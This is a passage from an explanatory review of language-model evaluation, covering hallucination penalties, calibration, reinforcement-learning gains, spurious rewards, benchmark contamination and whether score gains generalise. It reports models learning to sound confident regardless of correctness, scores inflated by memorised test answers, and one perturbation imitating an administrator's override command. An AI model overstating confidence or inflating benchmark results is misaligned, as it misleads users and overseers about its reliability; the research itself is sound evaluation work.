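The check reduced errors in all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it for every model, but would adopt it for every model if each error carried a penalty of 1. This change came mostly from applying the penalty in grading, since the check also improved scores when the questions didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the check. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

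This experiment shows which choice each scoring rule favours, but not how much hallucination the usual rule has caused. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees about the incentive but argues that new scoring rules will change training only where developers also train on the benchmark. Developers can do this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by using its questions for reinforcement learning and giving zero reward to any response without the right number. Kalai and colleagues would reply that scores also influence training indirectly, by affecting which models and methods developers choose. That is plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

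Two other objections concern the causes of hallucination. Abbott, in *Why language models hallucinate*, says that the argument confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. This objection applies to the account of pretraining but doesn't affect the arithmetic of scoring. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that pretraining optimises plausibility, not correctness. Midwest Frontier AI's *Hallucination Scoring & Old AP Test Scoring* finds merit in the argument but adds that models also misreport sources they are given. A penalty for wrong answers would prevent those mistakes only if the model had some signal that it might be wrong.

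### Confidence that matches success

Penalties therefore work best when a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. A. P. Dawid set out this standard in 1982 for weather forecasters, who should see rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. Calibration resembles the accuracy of a world model, except that the system predicts whether its own answer is right. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will answer when t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

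The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort N answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ (|B_m|/N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

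A model can have a low ECE and still give unreliable answers. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have an ECE of zero. So would a model that was right half the time and always 50% confident, though its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. To measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

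The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its success rate, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. One cause, described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, so the policy learns to sound sure. The chat format may contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

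Pretrained models aren't always well calibrated, however. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested several on mathematical reasoning and found an expected calibration error above 0.3 in every one, mostly from overconfidence. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers made the overconfidence worse. Pretrained models' good calibration on multiple-choice questions may therefore not extend to problems that require long reasoning.

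### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues changed the reward itself. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. At p = 0.6, honesty earns 0.36 on average and claiming certainty earns 0.20. A reward for correctness alone would be 0.6 in both cases.

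With a logarithmic penalty, a model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. If its best answer had a 10% chance of being right, giving it with 10% confidence would earn about −0.23 on average, while giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. With the Brier score, the best answer would earn 0.01 on average and the absurd answer would still earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions.

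| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the ordinary reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because more answers were right, not because the model had become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With accuracy at 63%, an ECE of 0.37 is what we would expect if the model claimed near-certainty about every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 also indicates that its confidence no longer carried any information about which answers were right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose, so training for a higher score had made the model's stated confidence in its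 answers less accurate.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because accuracy rose. Training the model instead on examples of correct answers restored its calibration, so the harm from reinforcement learning isn't permanent.

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and nearly eliminated the calibration error there, but the error was still 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that such combined rewards can't eliminate overconfidence without noticeably reducing performance. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports the basic finding. Across three small models, a reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and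 rewards based on the Brier score produced less. Evidence from the largest commercial models would be more informative, because they may already be better at estimating whether their answers are correct.

### Rankings that penalise wrong answers

Some benchmarks now subtract points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The score is

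100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

which is the rule above with L = 1. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists the same measure as "effective reliability".

Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, keeps a public leaderboard. The table combines the original results with those from the spring 2026 and September versions of the company's *AA-Omniscience* page and from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October without the questions that had become too easy.

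| Date | Highest accuracy | Net score of that model | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | about 0 and −10 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | 43 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | 46 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

The most accurate model never had the highest net score, although in September the difference was a single point. The differences can be larger further down the ranking. In the first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, for a net score of about −6. It ranked ahead of GPT-5, which answered 39% correctly and about 49% incorrectly, for a net score of about −10.

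Net scores can reward a model for declining too often, since one that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 models in the first results. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to doing this, and the one that answered least still attempted 42% of the questions. *KARL* (2026) uses a measure designed to keep models from declining too often, which puts more weight on avoiding errors when a model answers often and more on correct answers when it often abstains.

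The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable leads by 9 points without a penalty, but Carbon leads by 8 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.54, so Fable is the better choice only for someone who would rather have an answer with a 35% chance of being right than no answer. This assumes that neither model would change how often it answers if the instructions stated a different penalty, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test.

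## What training changes when a benchmark score rises

A benchmark score can rise after training because the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It can also rise because the model now succeeds more often at problems it used to solve occasionally, has become familiar with the form of the questions, or has memorised the answers. Evaluators can raise a score without any training, by improving the harness or allowing more attempts.

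| Source of the gain | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| New ability | Give the old and new versions many attempts at each problem | The new version solves problems that the old one always fails, with sound reasoning |
| More reliable use of an old ability | The same | The old version solves the same problems if it has enough attempts |
| Familiarity with the format | Ask the same questions in another form, or give both versions the same practice | The gain shrinks or disappears |
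| Memorised answers | Show only part of each question, and write new questions of equal difficulty | The model completes the old questions, and the gain is missing on the new ones |
| Better harness or more attempts | Run both versions in the same harness with the same number of attempts | The gain disappears |

One test is rarely enough to show that training gave a model a new ability. In ALFWorld, even rewards assigned by coin flip raised pass@64 sharply, probably in part because the agents stopped wasting turns on invalid commands. Solving problems that the model failed 64 times before training is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless evaluators also rule out better command formatting as the cause.

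### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The debate over whether training gives models new abilities is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final number is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.

In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model answers each problem several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the right answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences.

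If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will succeed in only 0.8% of groups of eight. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve some of the time.

### Solving fewer problems more often

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) can solve 90% of a set of problems, each with a probability of 0.1 per attempt. After training, it can solve only 60% of them, but each with a probability of 0.8 per attempt.

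| Attempts k | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 60.0% |
| 11 | 61.8% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 89.9% | 60.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model solves more than five times as many problems. From the eleventh attempt, the base model solves more.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They trained the version for images themselves and used other teams' versions for mathematics and programming. The trained models always led when few attempts were allowed per problem, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models always overtook them as the number of attempts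 grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In another of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, they found one for five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where guesses are unlikely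 to pass the unit tests, so guessing is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The crossing doesn't prove that the trained model has lost the ability to solve the other problems, because training may have made those solutions very rare instead of removing them. In the example above, suppose the model could still solve each of the missing 30% with a chance of 0.001 per attempt. Its pass@64 would be only 62%, but with 10,000 attempts it would reach 90% again. Whether the solutions are rare or gone hardly matters to a user, but it matters to a developer who wants to recover them with more training.

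Yue and colleagues also claim that every line of reasoning in the trained models already existed in their base models. The evidence for this is weaker. They showed that a base model gives high probability to the trained model's answers, but they used only two AIME problems and 16 answers from each model. Their comparison of solved problems is more persuasive, because the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model did.

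They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from long solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. The stronger model can supply successful solutions that the weaker one would almost never have found alone.

### Can reinforcement learning add an ability?

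Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. All six algorithms they tried left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. They suggest that better exploration, more training, or tasks where the model acts over several turns might help more.

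*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum controls which problems the model practises and when, for example by moving from easy to hard. GRPO makes the claim plausible. If easier practice raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.8% to 34%, and the model can start learning from the problem directly. But both sides expect training to raise pass@1, so to answer Yue and colleagues, the trained model would also have to stay ahead of its base at large k.

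In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report one apparent case of training raising a model above its previous limit. They generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 700 of each length. A program scored each answer by how close it was to the right one. On the other 300 problems, the trained model scored higher than the untrained model's best result in 16 attempts. The same training didn't do this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yue and colleagues used hundreds of attempts, and the untrained Qwen might also have matched the trained model's score if given more than 16.

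Wu and colleagues think the model learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Whether that is a new ability or a more reliable use of an old one depends partly on the length of the task. Suppose training does nothing except raise the chance of getting each step right from 0.8 to 0.98. On a ten-step problem, the chance of getting every step right rises from 11% to 82%, and a user of the old model could have matched that with a few dozen attempts. On a fifty-step problem, it rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 36%, which no practical number of attempts with the old model would match.

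The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore good evidence about relatively short reinforcement learning on self-contained problems with models from 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence of a general limit, especially for long tasks.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model improved at mathematics even when the rewards carried no information about the right answer.

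| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

These uninformative rewards rarely helped models from other families. OLMo2 stayed roughly level, and some Llama models got worse. Even for Qwen, the benefit depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, rewarding answers by coin flip added 10.2 points, and rewarding correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than every model in the study, the rewards that ignored correctness changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

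Random rewards should favour good and bad answers equally, so any consistent effect is surprising. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far training can move a token's probability before the model writes new answers. Once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, clipping blocks any further push in the same direction but still allows pushes back towards its starting value.

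In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token starts with a probability of 0.85, which gives it clipping limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so clipping never blocks an upward push, but it does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68. The token therefore tends to become more probable. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either, so the effects of clipping roughly cancel. As a result, random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

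Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and it got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues found that prompting the model to use code also improved its score.

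However, more frequent code can explain only part of the gain. If the two success rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%. That 11.5-point rise is about half of what the coin flips added, so the answers themselves must also have become more accurate.

Part of the remaining gain probably came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training should at least beat a prompt containing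 a few worked examples, which requires no training.

### Memorised answers

Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
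| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. This is hard to explain without contamination, because mathematical skill alone can't supply the missing end of a question.

The researchers used the random arithmetic problems to test the rewards on questions Qwen couldn't have seen. Correct rewards improved its score steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen on MATH-500 mainly by bringing out memorised answers.

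The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The arithmetic problems were new, but Qwen's confidence in its answers was also lower. In the ten-step problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has little effect. Random rewards might have raised Qwen's score on new problems where its confidence was high, even without any memorised answers. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help everywhere, but it doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of confidence.

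Later work hasn't settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that these rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes a mathematical account of how random rewards could help without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes evidence that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. The review describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

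The effect of training with random rewards depends on the starting model and the prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. When they replaced the questions with random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They suggest that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. If they are right, training with random rewards could reveal how much ability a model has but doesn't normally use.

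Developers try to prevent contamination by searching their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that a search for identical text alone misses paraphrased questions. Even a thorough search of new training tasks can't rule out that the model saw the test during pretraining. Testing the model on new questions can rule this out, provided they are as difficult as the old ones.

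### Preparing for the type of test

Training on questions of the same type as the test can also raise a model's score, even if the model never sees the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choosing that data by how well it improves benchmark scores. They regard the practice as legitimate, but it makes models hard to compare if some have had more of this training than others.

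They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

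The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models with the extra training also scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than older models without it, similar to the newer models' original lead.

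Memorisation is unlikely to explain newer models' lead on multiple-choice tests. On ARC and HellaSwag, two tests of science and common sense, evaluators usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when they stopped listing the options. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more about the subjects tested.

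The GSM8K result is more ambiguous. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a model to solve problems as well as familiarise it with their format. Equal scores afterwards show that older models could catch up with little further training, but they don't show that the newer models' original lead wasn't real. Without that training, a user would still have got more correct answers from a newer model. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents learn from practice on business tasks, specifies in advance what knowledge should carry over from practice and what will change in the test, because a gain might otherwise reflect only the reuse of a template.

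The adjustment can greatly reduce estimates of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much models released since November 2023 had raised the best accuracy available at each level of computing power. When all the models received the same preparation, the improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size. But newer models also tend to be smaller for the same pretraining compute, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B. Comparing models at equal computing power leaves out this real advantage.

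Practice also reduced the amount of pretraining older models needed to score above chance on MMLU. Before practice, they needed about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, around a seventeenth as much. The smaller models' original scores had probably understated what they knew because they couldn't handle the format.

### When a score is too low

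Evaluators can underestimate a model by using an unsuitable prompt or harness, or by giving it too few attempts. This is called under-elicitation. For example, Qwen scored lower with the chat template, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. Under-eliciting the starting model also makes later training look more effective than it was.

In the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) claim that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They ran 21 language models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, then calculated what a system could score by always making the best choice among them.

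| System | Average score | Average cut in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| Best model for each question, chosen beforehand | 88.8% | 54% |
| One attempt from every model, with a perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten attempts from every model, with a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

The 82% is therefore a reduction in errors, and the average score rises by only 12.8 points. The 82% is also an average of 16 separate percentages, so cutting the error rate on an easy benchmark from 2.6% to zero counts as a 100% reduction. Calculated from the average scores, errors fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, a 73% reduction.

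Fowler and colleagues correct for the optimiser's curse when they estimate the best model for each question, which lowers that score from 89.4% to 88.8%. The larger problem is their perfect judge, which always recognises a right answer and costs nothing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, one attempt from every model was enough to score 100%. But 21 blind guesses per question with the same judge would score 99.8%, so the result is almost no evidence of the models' capability.

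The attempts are also expensive. The paper's summary describes its comparisons as matched in cost, but its detailed results show the average cost rising from $0.17 for the best single model to $9.34 for all 210 attempts, about 55 times as much. The researchers think a system that stopped at the first right answer would cost much less, though it too would need a judge.

The lower figure of 54% assumes a selector that always picks the model most likely to succeed on each question, without judging finished answers. It is an upper limit on what such a selector could add.

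Extra attempts are most useful where a program can check them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, the score rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, and the average cost from $2.61 to $122.89. Those attempts were judged using the benchmark's own checks, and a user would need equally good ones to get much of that improvement.

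## Whether gains carry over to other tests

When a benchmark score rises, a second test can show how far the improvement extends. Researchers have used new questions of the same kind, altered versions of the old questions, other tasks in the same field, and questions from other fields. A gain that also appears on a very different test is good evidence of wider capability, while its disappearance on a similar test suggests that the model improved at little more than the original questions.

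### New photographs and new sums

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the best-known test of image recognition in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process used to build the original dataset, collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and giving paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every classifier they tested scored lower on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points.

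| Classifier | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Luck could account for only about one point of these drops. Either researchers had spent years adjusting their classifiers to the old photographs, or the new photographs were harder. Years of adjustment should have hurt the newest classifiers most, since they came last in a long series of attempts at the same test. Instead, they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Across all the classifiers, the scores lay close to the line

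new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent.

A model's lead over another can therefore carry over to a new test even when its score doesn't. PNASNet's original score of 82.9% isn't a reliable guide to how many photographs it will label correctly. But the original comparison with AlexNet is still useful for choosing between the two, because PNASNet led by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. The reverse can also happen. Suppose an old model scores 60% on the original test and 75% on an easier new one, while its successor scores 75% on both. The successor keeps the same score but loses its 15-point lead.

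A slope above 1 doesn't mean the real improvement was larger on the new test. On CIFAR-10, a test with small images that Recht and colleagues also repeated, the slope was 1.69. The best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one using an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, so the gap between them grew from 12.8 to 22.4 points. The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use to compare benchmarks predicts this for a harder version of a test, because the best scores on the old version were already near the maximum.

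Other evidence suggests that the new ImageNet photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest photographs they had collected. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured how often people matched each photograph to its label and corrected a statistical bias in the replication. This left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

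The pattern was different for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,205 new problems that people had written in the same style. Other people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new problems were probably no harder. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Other models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems.

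Harder questions would have lowered every model's score, as the new photographs did. The drop was uneven, which points to differences in training. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests that some of its questions were in their training data. But much of their ability carried over. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

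### Altered questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues built the 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling each one with new names and numbers 50 times. They reported that accuracy fell consistently across 25 language models and took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. In another version of the test, accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't.

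Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the same models again and found less evidence that new names and numbers matter. Their analysis gives each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = template's difficulty + effect of the new version

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant effect. The new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. In Phi-2, one of the other four, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, so its difficulty seems to have been with arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate.

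This weakens the 2024 conclusion, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points is hard to detect.

Stronger models handle new names and numbers well. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports accuracy of about 90% on GSM-Symbolic for DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, and similar accuracy on GSM8K. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several other ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with each altered problem weighted by how much of its text changed.

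| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Different wording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling and typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Unnecessary background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
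| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The first five kinds of change lowered the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than 3 points each, so for these models the gap has nearly closed. GPT-4o-mini still lost 21 points when Golsefid added irrelevant sentences. These sentences differed from the misleading clauses of 2024, so the result is only indirect evidence that the stronger models would now ignore those clauses too.

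Conflicting instructions remain a problem for all four models. At the most extreme level, the added text imitates an administrator's command to override the original task. Golsefid counts only the answer to the original problem as correct, although in ordinary use it isn't always clear which of two instructions a model should follow.

The largest remaining gap is in recognising questions that have no answer. The models recognised when a question left out essential information 92% to 95% of the time, but three of the four recognised an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway. The prompt's request for a final number may have encouraged this, but it didn't stop them from pointing out missing information. GSM8K can't detect this weakness because its problems are meant to have answers. These tests did not include the strongest models of 2026.

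### Other programming tasks

If tuning a model for SWE-bench makes it a better programmer, the model should also improve at other programming tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested this on Django, a Python framework for building websites. They chose Django because it accounts for 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so other Django tasks should be relatively familiar to a model tuned for that benchmark.

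The researchers made three tasks from 359 methods, which are functions attached to a larger unit of code:

- In generation, the model writes a method from a description and the rest of the file.
- In completion, it sees the file up to about halfway through the method and writes the remainder.
- In repair, it receives a file with one broken method and a report of the resulting errors, and has to find and correct the fault.

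The researchers chose which of Django's own tests should check each method by replacing the method with code that did nothing useful and recording which tests failed. A model's answer counts as correct only if it passes all of those tests. For a more distant comparison, they used 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new programming questions.

They then tested seven public models that other teams had tuned on records of agents resolving software issues. The table gives the base models' scores in per cent and the changes after tuning in percentage points. The SWE-bench scores come from the developers' own reports.

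| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 1.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
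| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 score changes on other tests were losses. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, even though it is the task most like SWE-bench. Six improved slightly at generation. The small differences may be due to chance, because a change of 2.5 points represents only nine methods and each model had one attempt at each method.

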